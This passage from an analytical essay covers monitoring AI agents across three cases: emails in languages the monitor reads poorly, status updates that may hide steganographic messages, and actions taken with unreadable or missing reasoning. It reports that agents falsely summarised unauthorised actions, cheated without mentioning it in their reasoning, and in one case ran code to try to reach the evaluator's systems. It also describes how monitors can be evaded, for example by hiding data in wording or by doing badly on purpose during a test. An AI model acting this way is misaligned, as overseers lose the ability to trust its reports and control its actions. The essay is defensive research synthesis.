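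Software can catch some of these errors. Demirkiran and Ernstberger required file names, addresses, dates and amounts to stay unchanged in their translations, and a monitor could apply the same check to the email. For text that starts in English, *CultureGuard* (2025) describes translating it into the other language and back, then checking whether the safety label has changed. Asking another model whether the translation is faithful is riskier. In a pilot for *HaloGuard 1.0*, such a model rejected 29 of 30 Amharic translations that manual review found accurate.

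Even with a good translation, the monitor reads a different text from the one the customer receives. The monitor reads English and the customer receives Amharic, so the approval depends on the translation being right. Decoding avoids this problem because the deployment software could run the same settings that the monitor had read.

### Finding a better reader, or limiting the stakes

Switching monitors may help more than adjusting a threshold, because another monitor may handle the language much better. In tests by Du and colleagues, all eight models built on Qwen3.8 lost between 13.6 and 17.8 points of accuracy in Tamil, while the other 17 models lost between 2.9 and 5.7. Two models from the same developer, built on different base models, lost 15 and 3 points.

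To find the better monitor, the developer should test with text that native speakers wrote or translated. Du and colleagues tested models on two Tamil translations of the same reading questions. The models scored 15.3 points lower than in English on the human translation, but only 6.2 points lower on a language model's translation. The requests in Demirkiran and Ernstberger's test were also machine-translated, so real users' requests may cause larger changes than the table shows.

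Sabadin and colleagues recommend sending uncertain cases to human reviewers who speak the language. For the Amharic email, that person could be the user, who can often read what they asked the agent to write. The user can catch the agent's mistakes but is no safeguard against harm they intend. People also approve things carelessly, as most of Anthropic's testers did.

The developer can also allow actions that would do little damage whatever the text says. For example, the agent could save the email as a draft without the monitor having to judge the Amharic. This rule would not let the agent send the email, even to a known customer without an attachment, because the message itself could contain a password. The approach suits drafts and private notes, but it would leave the agent unable to finish much of its work.

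### Refusing by language

Refusing every email the monitor handles poorly is the simplest response and would prevent the most misses, but it would withhold the service from people who did nothing suspicious. An English speaker could send the same refund notice without difficulty. An agent can usually replace an encoded string with a clearer format, but a user can't be expected to change their language or their customers'.

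Suppose users send 10,000 emails in English and 10,000 in Amharic, and ten in each group are harmful, so an email's language does not help predict whether it is harmful. A monitor with TS-Guard's error rates from the table would stop about nine of the ten harmful emails in each language. It would also wrongly refuse about 709 harmless emails in English and 889 in Amharic, a difference of 180.

If the developer refuses all Amharic emails instead, wrong refusals rise from 889 to 9,990, and the rule stops about one more harmful email. TS-Guard's rates are for Amharic requests, and it may be less accurate on Amharic emails. If it missed half of the harmful ones, the rule would stop five more, and would wrongly refuse about 1,800 more harmless emails for each one. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much damage one harmful email can do.

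But weak checking also harms the people the fairness objection is meant to protect. If a hostile web page hijacks an Amharic speaker's agent, any private data the agent leaks is probably that speaker's. Nemotron Nano 9B misses 46% of unsafe actions when the request is in English and 53% when it is in Amharic. Sabadin and colleagues warn that harm may have occurred even when a system flags nothing in a language it handles poorly. They cite Amnesty International's finding that Meta's moderation failed to detect and respond properly to posts targeting Tigrayans during the war in northern Ethiopia. All three authors have ties to a company that sells harm-detection software, which gives them an interest in the argument, but they tested only open systems. Attackers may also switch to whichever language gets the weakest checks, which would make the harm rates in the example unequal.

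This reply is a strong argument against letting the emails through but a weaker one for refusing them all, since that protects users mainly by leaving them without the service. Loosening the threshold for Amharic could bring wrong refusals down to the English rate, but it would let more harmful emails through. To reduce both errors, the developer has to improve how well the monitor reads Amharic or use one that reads it better.

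Until then, translation and human review treat Amharic speakers better than a blanket refusal does, though still not equally. If a reviewer takes two hours to answer, every escalated Amharic email arrives two hours late. The developer can reduce the burden by escalating only emails that could do serious damage and by not counting refusals against a user's account. In the example, about 1.2% of refused English emails are harmful but only 1.0% of refused Amharic ones, so a penalty based on refusals would punish Amharic speakers for the monitor's mistakes.

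## Readable text that may carry a hidden message

Suppose the agent has finished the deployment and writes a short update for a second agent, which schedules releases. The first agent reports that the new version is on the test server, that memory use is normal and that two tests still fail. The monitor can read every sentence, so default refusal does not apply, but the wording could also encode the server's password for a reader who knows how to extract it.

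Unlike encryption, steganography hides the existence of a message, so the developer needs either a way to detect hidden messages or a response that doesn't depend on detecting them.

### The prisoners' problem

This situation is usually described with a story from *The Prisoners' Problem and the Subliminal Channel* (Simmons, 1984). Two prisoners, Alice and Bob, want to plan an escape, but a warden, Willie, inspects all their letters and will put them both in solitary confinement if he finds an encrypted one. Willie's rule is a kind of default refusal, and it leads the prisoners to use steganography, hiding their plan in letters that look innocent.

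Simmons used the prison story as a ruse to get academics interested in arms control work that was classified at the time, according to *On The Limits of Steganography* (Anderson and Petitcolas, 1998). The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to place sensors in each other's nuclear facilities. The sensors were supposed to report some facts, such as the number of missiles, but not others, such as their location. Each side therefore had to work out how the other might use its equipment to smuggle out forbidden data.

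In *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, Simmons later summarised his finding that a hidden message could take up part of the code that proves who sent a letter, without changing the letter itself. If that code had r bits and the hidden message used l of them, only r − l were left to prove the sender's identity. Reading the letters more carefully would not have helped Willie, because the hidden message was not in the part he read.

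Anderson and Petitcolas distinguish two kinds of warden. A passive warden reads the letters and raises the alarm if he finds a hidden message. An active warden changes the letters before delivery to destroy any hidden message, even if he doesn't know whether there is one. Wartime postal censors were active wardens. They deleted the X's that lovers put in letters and moved the hands of watches in shipments. One censor changed a telegram from "father is dead" to "father is deceased", and the recipient wired back to ask whether father was dead or deceased.

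A monitor that can only approve or refuse is a passive warden. It can stop the status update only if it has reason to suspect a hidden message.

### Comparing a text with innocent text

The classical definition of steganography gives a passive warden a statistical test. It compares texts that carry hidden messages with innocent texts, and a hiding method counts as secure if the two groups are hard to tell apart. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, restate a known result about how well any detector can do. If half of the texts carry a message, the best possible detector is right with probability

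(1 + TV) / 2,

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two groups have identical statistics and 1 if they don't overlap. With a TV of 0.1, the best detector is right 55% of the time, which is hardly better than tossing a coin. With a TV of 0 it can only guess, and researchers have built methods that achieve this when the statistics of the innocent text are known exactly.

The test also requires a supply of innocent examples. An investigator who suspects a photograph can take more pictures with the same camera and compare them. The developer has no equivalent for the agent's status updates. They could collect thousands, but to label any of them innocent they would already have to know which ones hide something. Updates from a different model are a poor substitute, because models differ in how they write. Anderson and Petitcolas identified this weakness in 1998, writing that any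 theory of steganography depends critically on a model of the innocent text.

Some developers instead ask another language model whether a text looks suspicious. Anwar and colleagues point out that this check can miss a message hidden in normal prose, or flag odd wording that is a harmless by-product of training.

Another option is to examine the model rather than its text. *Now You (Still) See Me* (2026) describes models trained to hide 32 secret bits in their answers, and tests that compare a model's internal activity with that of the original model it was trained from. At least one of the two kinds of test detected every model in the first group, with a threshold set for 5% false positives. This method doesn't need innocent text, but it requires access to the model's internals and an earlier version that the developer trusts. The result applies to the model as a whole, so it would help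 a developer decide whether to use an agent, but not help the monitor decide what to do about one update.

Even a perfect detector of hidden information would flag some harmless text. For example, companies that provide language models may watermark the output with a hidden mark that identifies its source. Margaret Thatcher reportedly had government word processors mark documents in a similar way during the 1980s to trace leaks. The developer wants to know whether the hidden information helps somebody do something harmful.

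### Comparing two readers

A useful hidden message should affect what its reader does, so Anwar and colleagues compare two readers of the same text. The receiver is an agent that may know how to extract a hidden message, and the sentinel is a trusted agent of similar ability that doesn't know how. If the text helps the receiver much more than the sentinel, it probably contains something that only the receiver can use.

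To measure this, they define usable information by how much it improves a particular reader's performance at a particular task. An encrypted file contains as much information as the original in the ordinary mathematical sense, but a reader without the key can't use it. Likewise, a French text contains no usable information for someone who reads only English.

Let X be the task, Y the correct answer and Z the text. U(Y | X) is the best average score the reader can achieve from the task alone, and U(Y | X, Z) is the best average score with the text as well. The usable information in the text is the difference:

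I(Z → Y) = U(Y | X, Z) − U(Y | X)

This can't be negative, because a reader is always free to ignore the text. The steganographic gap is the receiver's usable information minus the sentinel's:

gap = I(receiver) − I(sentinel)

The size of the gap depends on how the task is scored, so there is also a normalised version, which divides the gap by the receiver's usable information:

normalised gap = gap / I(receiver) = 1 − I(sentinel) / I(receiver)

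Suppose the developer gives both agents multiple-choice questions about things the status updates shouldn't reveal, such as the server's private settings. Without the updates, each agent answers 40% correctly. With them, the receiver answers 70% correctly and the sentinel 50%. The updates raise the receiver's score by 30 points and the sentinel's by 10, so the gap is 20 points. Dividing this by the receiver's 30-point gain gives a normalised gap of about 0.67, which means that two thirds of the receiver's gain was unavailable to the sentinel.

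The 10 points that both agents gained mean that the updates reveal some private settings openly, and an ordinary monitor should be able to catch that.

### Does the measure work?

Anwar and colleagues tested the gap on hidden messages they created themselves, because the models they studied had little ability to hide messages on their own. Most tests used reasoning text, with the same model as both sender and receiver.

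In the simplest test, a model solved school maths problems and wrote out its reasoning. The receiver saw the original reasoning, while the sentinel saw a version in which a program had enciphered some of the words. The next test used models trained to track a series of coin flips using code words, and sentinels that knew none or half of the code. The most realistic test used GPT-4.1, trained on 2,000 to 6,000 examples of enciphered reasoning. The model had to write a program containing a backdoor, and the readers had to work out from its reasoning which secret input opened the backdoor. The table gives some of the results, in percentage points of accuracy except for the last column.

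| Test | Receiver's gain | Sentinel's gain | Gap | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, half of the words enciphered | 58.8 | 34.9 | 23.9 | 0.41 |
| Maths, all words enciphered | 59.2 | 0.0 | 59.2 | 1.00 |
| Coin flips, sentinel knows half of the code | 52 | 37 | 15 | 0.29 |
| Coin flips, sentinel knows none of the code | 51.2 | 3.5 | 47.7 | 0.93 |
| Backdoor (5,000 examples), GPT-4.1 as sentinel | 86.7 | 77.7 | 9.0 | 0.10 |
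| Backdoor (5,000 examples), GPT-5 as sentinel | 86.7 | 30.3 | 56.3 | 0.65 |

As expected, the gap grew as the sentinel understood less of the text, and it was close to zero when the sentinel and receiver were the same model. The backdoor results are more surprising because GPT-5, the stronger model, understood much less of the enciphered reasoning than GPT-4.1 did. Anwar and colleagues suggest that GPT-4.1 had an advantage because it belongs to the same family as the receiver, or that GPT-5 has stricter safeguards. Either way, a developer can't assume that the most capable model is the best sentinel.

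The result also depends on what the readers are asked. In another test on enciphered maths reasoning, the cipher left the numbers readable, so both readers could still work out the answers and the gap for that task was under 1 point. But when they had to say whether the text contained a remark about being tested, the receiver was right 95% of the time and the sentinel 50%, which is no better than chance. A developer who had asked only about the maths would have concluded that the text hid nothing.

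A separate experiment is closer to the status update, because it used summaries that one part of a process writes for another to act on. Models learned to summarise loan applications in a way that secretly conveyed the applicant's nationality, which determined the correct decision. In all six versions of the experiment, each with a different hiding method, the receiver made the right decision every time. The sentinel, which had learned the same job from 1,500 normal summaries, did 27 to 52 percentage points worse, and this gap revealed the hidden message in every version. Part of the largest gap, however, arose because the summaries in that version were written in a style unfamiliar to the sentinel. When it first rewrote them in its own style, its accuracy rose from 48% to 65%.

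Text can carry information it shouldn't without hiding it from anyone. In an earlier version of the loan test, a model learned to give its summaries a negative tone for English applicants and a positive one for Welsh applicants. The receiver and the sentinel both predicted the decision correctly 88% of the time, so there was no positive gap. By this definition the summaries weren't steganographic, because any capable model could detect the tone. They still led to decisions based on nationality, and a developer would need a different test to detect that.

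### What the gap can't tell a monitor

The scores are averages over many texts, so the gap can show that an agent tends to hide useful information, but not that a particular update contains any. Measuring the gap is therefore better suited to testing agents before deployment than to deciding on individual actions. The developer could replay a thousand old status updates to the release agent and to a sentinel, and look for a gap. The developer can't do this if the agent emails a stranger, because the developer has no access to the receiver.

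Anwar and colleagues state three conditions for using the measure. The developer must be able to intercept the text and show it to both readers. The developer also needs a safe way to observe their responses, such as a sandbox. Finally, the hidden information must affect what the receiver does during the test. If the receiver stores it and acts on it a month later, the gap may be zero.

The developer also has to choose the right task and know the correct answers. Anwar and colleagues prove that for any finite list of tasks, there could be a hidden message that none of them reveals. Adding tasks still helps, because a message then goes undetected only if it is irrelevant to all of them. They also prove that a hidden message may be useless in the test but become useful when the receiver learns another fact after deployment. The test should therefore resemble the real situation as closely as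 possible.

A positive gap can also appear when the text hides nothing, because a sentinel that is worse at the task will get less out of it. In the maths test, however, a small sentinel started at only 15% accuracy and gained more from the plain reasoning than the receiver did, which produced a gap of −19 points. Anwar and colleagues recommend trying several sentinels. If even capable ones fall well short of the receiver, steganography becomes more likely.

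A receiver that knows about the test could also do badly on purpose to make the gap disappear. It would have to match the sentinel's performance quite closely, which is harder if the developer keeps the sentinel's identity secret. None of these experiments tested this defence, because the receivers were all trying to do well. The hidden messages were also artificial. Models may now be better at inventing their own. *STEGOGUARD-LM* (Dimgba and Williams, 2026) cites recent work in which agents with tools built sophisticated steganographic systems.

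### Rewriting the message

A monitor that can't tell whether the status update hides anything can still act as an active warden by having another model paraphrase the update and sending the new version to the release agent. This gives the monitor an alternative to refusing or approving the update. The release agent still gets the information it needs, but a hidden message that depended on the exact wording is likely to be lost. The system must send only the paraphrase, for the same reason that it should run only the settings the monitor has read. It can log the original in case someone needs to investigate.

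Dimgba and Williams tested whether rewriting could remove messages hidden in the word choice of 104 ordinary answers. When a small language model rewrote every answer, the receiver could no longer recover the full message in 103 of the 104 cases. When the model rewrote only answers flagged by a detector set to raise very few false alarms, it stopped one message. With a more sensitive setting, it stopped 72 but also rewrote 35 of 104 answers that hid nothing.

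The detector had looked much better in the overall results. At the strict setting, it caught half of all the hidden messages in the study: all 104 of one kind, 51 of 104 of another, and one of the 104 hidden in word choice. A developer who saw only the overall figure might have trusted the detector to catch messages hidden in word choice, which it almost always missed.

The monitor can paraphrase every message because a needless paraphrase does much less harm than a needless refusal. If the monitor refuses a harmless update, the release agent doesn't get it, but a paraphrased update still arrives, though it may lose some detail. These hidden messages were only one to four bits each, and Dimgba and Williams checked only whether one particular decoder could recover them. They also used automatic scores to measure the quality of the rewritten answers and didn't check whether every fact had survived.

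In the loan experiment, a mild paraphraser failed to remove five of the six hidden channels. Anwar and colleagues also tried a more aggressive paraphraser, which disrupted more channels but did more damage to the text. A model that compared the versions classified 16% of the aggressive paraphraser's summaries as having distorted or lost relevant content, compared with 3% of the mild one's. For example, the aggressive paraphraser changed annual expenses to monthly ones without changing the figure, and "12 years" to "a decade and a half".

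Aggressive paraphrasing also made the sentinel more likely to approve loans. On summaries with no hidden message, the share of bad loans it rejected fell from 67% to 59%, while the share of good loans it accepted rose slightly. The paraphrases were vaguer and had lost some of the reasons for rejection. The same could happen to the status update if "two tests still fail" became "testing is nearly complete". The developer should have software check that the numbers, names and dates are unchanged, as with a translation. They should also try the paraphraser on harmless updates to see whether the release agent makes different decisions.

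The gap can help in choosing a paraphraser. Anwar and colleagues trained a small model to paraphrase the coin-flip reasoning so that the gap would shrink without changing the receiver's answers. This cut the normalised gap from 0.93 to 0.06, compared with 0.91 for a paraphraser trained without that goal. The receiver gained as much from the text as before, but the sentinel's gain rose from 3.5 points to 48, so the paraphraser had put the hidden information into plain words. That wouldn't stop a leak by itself, but a monitor could see from the paraphrase what it was about to approve. The training needed a known receiver, a sentinel and a task with correct answers. A developer may have these for two agents in the same company, but not for email in general.

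Anthropic has used paraphrasing to test whether a model's reasoning contains hidden information. In the procedure Anwar and colleagues describe, Anthropic trains one copy of an earlier model on the original reasoning and another on a paraphrased version, then compares their performance. If the second copy does worse, the paraphraser may have removed a hidden message, or useful information that was openly stated. If both do equally well, there may have been no hidden message, or the paraphraser may have left one in place. The test is therefore hard to interpret unless the developer first establishes what the paraphraser removes.

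### Content that can't be paraphrased

Paraphrasing suits prose that one agent writes for another, because the reader usually needs the meaning rather than the exact words. It is less suitable for a contract, or for an email that a user has worded carefully, and it breaks some kinds of content completely.

If a paraphraser changes one character of a hash, the digital fingerprint of a file, the hash no longer matches the file. If it changes source code, the code may stop working or, worse, keep working but do something different. The developer can process such text with ordinary software instead of a language model. If the status update has to include a file's hash, a program can compute and insert it, so the agent never chooses the characters. A program can also insert the test results straight from the log. For source code, a formatter can standardise the spacing without changing what the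 program does. More thorough rewriting is possible, but it needs tools that preserve the program's behaviour. Anderson and Petitcolas mention that Intel automatically replaced fragments of its security code with equivalent ones.

A language model can't paraphrase an image or a recording either, but software can often alter one slightly. If the sender can add some noise to a picture without anyone noticing, so can the warden. Anderson and Petitcolas altered recordings that carried hidden copyright marks. In classical music, they could delete or duplicate one sound sample in 500 without any audible difference, and such changes were enough to confuse a typical marking scheme. The developer shouldn't alter medical scans, where a small detail may matter, or digitally signed files.

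### Limiting who receives the text and how much it can carry

If the developer can neither detect a hidden message nor reliably remove it, they can still limit its effects, for example by controlling who receives the text. A hidden password is harmless if nobody who can extract it sees the update. The developer could let the agent send updates to the user and to the release agent, but not post them on a public website or send them to addresses the user hasn't approved. This is easy to enforce, because the monitor can read the recipient's address even if it can't tell whether the wording hides a message.

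The restriction also has to cover what the release agent does with the update. If the agent copies it into a public changelog, anyone can read the text. The release agent might also be the intended receiver, particularly if it is another copy of the same model. In that case, the developer can limit what the agent can do with a hidden message, for example by denying it network access.

The other way is to limit how much the text can carry. Anderson and Petitcolas explain that a warden who can't separate the hidden message from the rest of the content can at least reduce how much gets through by adding changes of his own. A developer can go further and replace free text with a form. If the agent has to choose one of eight statuses, its choice can convey at most three bits, since 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. A random 12-character password made from the 94 printable characters on a keyboard contains about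 79 bits, so the agent would need at least 27 updates to send it that way. The highest-capacity method in Dimgba and Williams's study hid one bit in each token, so a single 256-token answer could have held three such passwords.

A form has the same drawback as the typed tools for deployment. "Tests failing" is one of the eight statuses, but the release agent may need to know which tests failed and why. The developer could add a field for the names of the failed tests and have software fill it in from the log. Explaining the cause would still require free text, which the system could paraphrase or show only to the user.

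Limiting the amount of hidden information protects large secrets better than small ones. Anwar and colleagues note that a single hidden bit can produce a large gap if an important decision depends on it. Three bits are too few for a password but enough to tell another agent to start or wait. If one such signal could cause serious harm, the developer has to restrict what the receiving agent can do, because even the shortest form has room for that signal.

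## Readable actions with unreadable or missing reasoning

After the deployment, the agent asks to give another engineer's account read access to the test server's logs for a week. The monitor can interpret the whole command, but the agent's reasoning is a string of fragments nobody can follow, or the agent wrote none at all. The developer has to decide whether the monitor should refuse a readable action because the reasoning behind it is unreadable or missing.

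Neither Anthropic's classifier nor OpenAI's reviewer sees this reasoning. If either company told its monitor to refuse actions without readable reasoning, the monitor would have to refuse everything until the company showed it the reasoning.

### Encoded reasoning and absent reasoning

*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) names three forms that encoded reasoning could take. In linguistic drift, the model's writing turns into a language of its own. In steganography, the chain of thought hides the real steps. In alien reasoning, the model relies on concepts that people don't have, so a reader could know every word and still not follow the argument.

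Refusing whatever looks illegible would mostly catch linguistic drift, because anyone can see that the text has stopped making sense. It would miss steganography entirely, and an overseer can't use the steganographic gap to decide a single case. Alien reasoning might look like a difficult technical argument, and the monitor could easily write a confident but wrong summary of it and approve it.

Reasoning can also be missing because the model worked everything out internally, or because its design lets it reason at length without producing text, which Schulz calls neuralese. Models can benefit even from writing meaningless filler, since each extra token gives them more computation.

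Missing reasoning matters more when the model needed it. Schulz builds on research that distinguishes a chain of thought the model needs to reach its answer from one that justifies an answer it could have reached anyway. Giving an engineer access to some logs takes no working out, so a paragraph of reasoning about it would be no stronger evidence than the agent's own description of an encoded string. Planning to copy a company's data out through several servers does take working out, because the agent has to keep track of many steps somewhere.

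Missing reasoning is more suspicious when the action was hard to plan. Suppose tests have shown that an agent can't plan a certain kind of action without writing. If it then takes such an action after writing nothing readable, it probably reasoned in a form the monitor couldn't see.

Schulz proposes a similar way to build a safety case, a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The developer shows that the model can't cause the catastrophe without its chain of thought, and that a monitor would detect any chain of thought that made it possible. Tests of the first claim can err in both directions. They can overestimate what the model can do without a chain of thought if it works through the problem in its answer instead. They can underestimate it if the model does badly on purpose, or if it would do better with filler text that the testers didn't provide.

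### Measuring legibility and coverage

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025), which Google DeepMind published in October 2025, describes a way to check whether models' reasoning is readable. A language model grades each chain of thought on two scales from 0 to 4. Legibility is how well a person could follow the text, even if the argument is wrong. A score of 0 means the text is gibberish or in a different language from the user's, 2 means only parts make sense, and 4 means all of it does. Coverage is how much of the reasoning needed for the answer appears in the text, from none of the steps (0) to all of them (4).

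Their grading instructions illustrate the difference with a right triangle whose short sides are 3 and 4. If the question is in English and the model gives a complete derivation in German, it scores 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage. If it writes only that it must compute the square root of 25, it scores 4 for legibility but 2 for coverage, because it leaves out where the 25 came from.

To check the grader, Emmons and colleagues deliberately degraded good chains of thought. They encoded some in base64, rewrote some in an invented language, and switched others to a new language every few words. Legibility scores fell from nearly 100% of the maximum to between 0 and 50%. When they removed paragraphs or an important step, coverage scores fell, but the remaining text often stayed legible.

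They then graded five models on difficult science, mathematics and puzzle questions, using only questions each model had answered correctly. The table gives average scores as percentages of the maximum, first with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the grader and then with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Model | Legibility (Pro) | Coverage (Pro) | Legibility (Flash) | Coverage (Flash) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8 | 99.4 | 99.7 | 99.5 |
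| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.9 | 97.9 | 99.9 | 98.0 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.7 | 96.7 | 99.6 | 96.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2 | 98.1 | 97.8 | 97.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 97.3 | 95.3 | 93.6 | 94.0 |

When Pro graded legibility, no chain of thought scored below 2, and those that lost points were mostly repetitive or convoluted rather than encoded. The gaps in coverage are more relevant to monitoring. Qwen3 sometimes appeared to guess at a crucial step and hide the guess, and DeepSeek-R1 sometimes left out most of the calculations.

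These scores are little help in judging the request for log access. Emmons and colleagues chose hard questions because models have to write out their reasoning to solve them, whereas most of an agent's actions are easy. They also measured only how models write by default, not when they are trying to hide something. A fluent text with a hidden message could score 4 for legibility. Coverage measures whether a reader could reach the answer from the text, but the model may have reached it some other way.

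Legibility would also be a poor trigger for refusal because it measures what the user can read unaided. If a user writes in Amharic and the agent reasons in English, the reasoning scores 0, even though a monitor trained mostly on English would read it more easily than Amharic. Emmons and colleagues chose this strict standard to get an early warning of changes in a model, and they suggest running the test before release.

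### Models can do more without writing it down

The five models in the table are more than a year old, and newer ones depend less on written reasoning. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report that many properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they expected.

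One of their tests measured how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve with no written working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models AISI had tested before was problems that would take such a student about six minutes. The test covered only mathematics, so it doesn't show that GPT-6 Astra could do 40 minutes' worth of planning for an attack on a company's servers without writing anything down. But developers can no longer assume that a model has to write something down to do a moderately hard task.

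OpenAI had looked for the causes a month earlier in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), using two indirect measures of how hard a model is to monitor: how much it can do without a chain of thought, and how well it can control what its chain of thought contains. Models did more without a chain of thought if they had lower perplexity (they predicted text better) after their initial training, and some changes to their architecture had the same effect. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and training on text written by other models could both increase control. OpenAI's researchers call the measures imperfect, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

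This is a change from March 2026, when OpenAI reported that models had surprisingly little control over their reasoning, and that this control fell with further training after the initial stage. AISI's tests are consistent with the later result. 凤凰网科技 reports that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The tests don't show how often models do this without being told to.

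In initial training, developers aim for lower perplexity, which means better text prediction. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that models which predict text better can consistently do more without writing out their reasoning. If that is right, ordinary progress makes written reasoning less necessary, even if nobody wants to conceal anything.

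Architecture is more of a choice, and outsiders often can't see what a company has chosen. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wants companies to publish their models' opaque serial depth and outside evaluators to check the figures. Opaque serial depth is roughly how long a chain of computation a model can carry out between pieces of readable text. Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that safety researchers believe Astra reasons less in visible text, and that OpenAI's chief scientist had asked developers to report such changes in a co-authored 2025 paper.

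As models write less before harmless actions, missing reasoning becomes weaker evidence of harm. Suppose an older agent leaves out its reasoning before 10% of harmless actions and 30% of harmful ones. Missing reasoning then triples the odds that an action is harmful. If a newer agent leaves it out before 60% of harmless actions and 70% of harmful ones, the odds rise by only a sixth. These percentages are invented. A developer could measure the real share for harmless actions from ordinary logs, but would need tests to measure it for harmful ones.

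### Reasons to refuse

The best argument for refusing actions without readable reasoning is that some actions are acceptable only when done for certain reasons. Suppose an agent that handles loan applications sets one applicant's status to "declined". Any monitor can read this action, but a monitor that sees only the action can't tell why the agent took it. The decision may be fine if the agent based it on the applicant's debts, but it is discrimination if the agent based it on their nationality.

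Missing reasoning also makes a decision harder to account for afterwards. If the applicant asks why the bank turned them down and the agent left no reasons, an employee can find a plausible one in the file, but could probably have found an equally plausible reason to approve the loan. The bank would be giving the applicant a justification that played no part in the decision. An investigator has a similar problem if the engineer turns out to have had no right to the logs. The agent may have misread a ticket, followed an instruction planted on a web page, or known that it was breaking a rule. The command in the log is the same in all three cases, but the developer would need to fix different things.

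Asking the agent afterwards is unreliable. Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026), in *The Agent Knew*, ran simulated office tasks with four open-weight models. When an agent took an action it had seen was not allowed, its final report misrepresented what had happened in 5% to 71% of cases, depending on the model. Some agents acted first and then asked for permission as if they had not yet acted. Among 1,081 violations, the final report was false in 70% of those followed by such a request and in 8% of the others.

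Reading an agent's reasoning before it acts does help. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that this lets a monitor look for intent to misbehave, although some misbehaviour will go unnoticed and such monitoring may not remain possible. OpenAI researchers found in *Monitoring Monitorability* that monitors did better when they read a model's reasoning than when they saw only its actions. Reasoning is especially useful when a harmful plan consists of steps that each look harmless. Giving another account access to some logs looks routine, but if the agent has written that the account will collect passwords from them, the monitor has a reason to stop it.

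### Reasons to judge the action alone

These arguments show that readable reasoning is valuable, but a refusal rule also depends on missing reasoning being a good sign of trouble and readable reasoning being reassuring. Neither assumption is reliable. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* describes AISI tests in which models often cheated without mentioning it in their chain of thought. Sometimes a model considered whether a step counted as cheating and then took it anyway. The most serious case came to light when a model's action set off a security alert. The model had run code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own systems.

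Many cases that seem to depend on the agent's purpose depend instead on whether it had permission. Fayyazi and colleagues built each of their tasks in two versions that differ in a single fact, such as a line in a policy, a message from the owner or the status of a ticket, and that fact decides whether the agent may take the action. A monitor that can look up the fact doesn't need the agent's reasoning. For the log request, it could check whether the engineer is on the project and whether the user asked for the change. If both are true, the agent's private reasons rarely matter. If neither is, a well-written explanation shouldn't persuade the monitor to approve the request.

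The loan case is harder because the agent is allowed to decline applications. A readable chain of thought wouldn't settle the matter, since the agent could write about debts while responding to nationality. The bank would do better to make the reason part of the action. The tool could require the agent to choose a ground for refusal, such as debts above a set share of income, and software could check that ground against the application. To find out whether nationality influences the agent, the bank could resubmit old applications with only the nationality changed and see whether the decisions change. The applicant would get a checked reason, and the bank would get evidence about the agent's general conduct, though not proof of what happened in a particular case.

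AISI found that recent models evade monitors that see only their actions more often than earlier models did. This is a reason to use the reasoning when it is available, rather than to refuse actions whenever it isn't. AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly where misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning to carry out.

For most actions, the monitor should decide based on what the action does and whether the agent is permitted to do it. Missing reasoning can justify a closer look, particularly if the action would have taken a lot of planning. Refusal makes sense when the action's acceptability depends on the agent's reason and the agent gives none that anyone can check. This applies to a loan rejection with no stated ground, but usually not to the request for log access.

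### Reading the model's internal states

The monitor may be able to use evidence that the agent doesn't write at all. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a probe, a small program that turns these numbers into a score. They collect activations from actions they have already labelled as acceptable or not, and fit a weight to each number so that the two groups get different scores. For a new action, with activations *h*, weights *w* and a constant *b*, the score is

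score = w · h + b

where w · h means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. If the score exceeds a threshold, the probe flags the action. The model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds very little work.

Fayyazi and colleagues read the activations at the end of the agent's reasoning, just before it wrote the tool call. Their more than 200,000 runs used 24 templates for simulated tasks such as access grants, data exports and backups. They trained a probe to distinguish an unauthorised action from the same action when it was allowed, because otherwise it might have learned to flag every access grant. On new runs, the probe flagged 84% to 98% of violations, depending on the model, and 7% to 14% of authorised critical actions. They estimate that it used about a hundred-millionth as much computing power as the agent and a billionth as much as a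 monitor that reads the chain of thought.

When the agent wrote out its reasoning normally, that monitor predicted violations slightly better than the probe did. The probe did better when Fayyazi and colleagues pressed agents to keep any mention of permissions out of their reasoning, and then tried to predict which agents would give a false report. The chance that a false report scored higher than an honest one was 88% for the probes and 65% for the monitor, where 50% is no better than guessing. So the activations helped most where the reasoning had become less informative, although this result concerns reports and not the actions themselves.

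*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, 2026) tested a case with no written reasoning. Qwen3-32B, with its reasoning mode switched off, had to keep a secret, such as a deployment password, while another agent asked for it over up to 20 rounds. A probe read the model's activations just before each reply, with its threshold set to flag 5% of replies in conversations where nobody asked for the secret. In 89 test conversations where the other agent did ask, the probe caught 31 of the 38 replies that leaked the secret (82%). A language model that read the conversation caught 10 (26%) at a similar flag rate.

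Most of that difference came from training rather than from the activations. Raghav trained a simple text classifier, which only counts words, on the same labelled replies. It ranked a leaking reply above a harmless one 96% of the time, compared with 98% for the probe and 75% for the untrained language model. A developer without access to a model's activations might therefore get much of the benefit by training an ordinary monitor on examples of the behaviour. The leaks in this test were exact copies of the secret, so a plain text search would have caught them. Raghav didn't test reworded or encoded leaks, where a warning from the activations would be more valuable.

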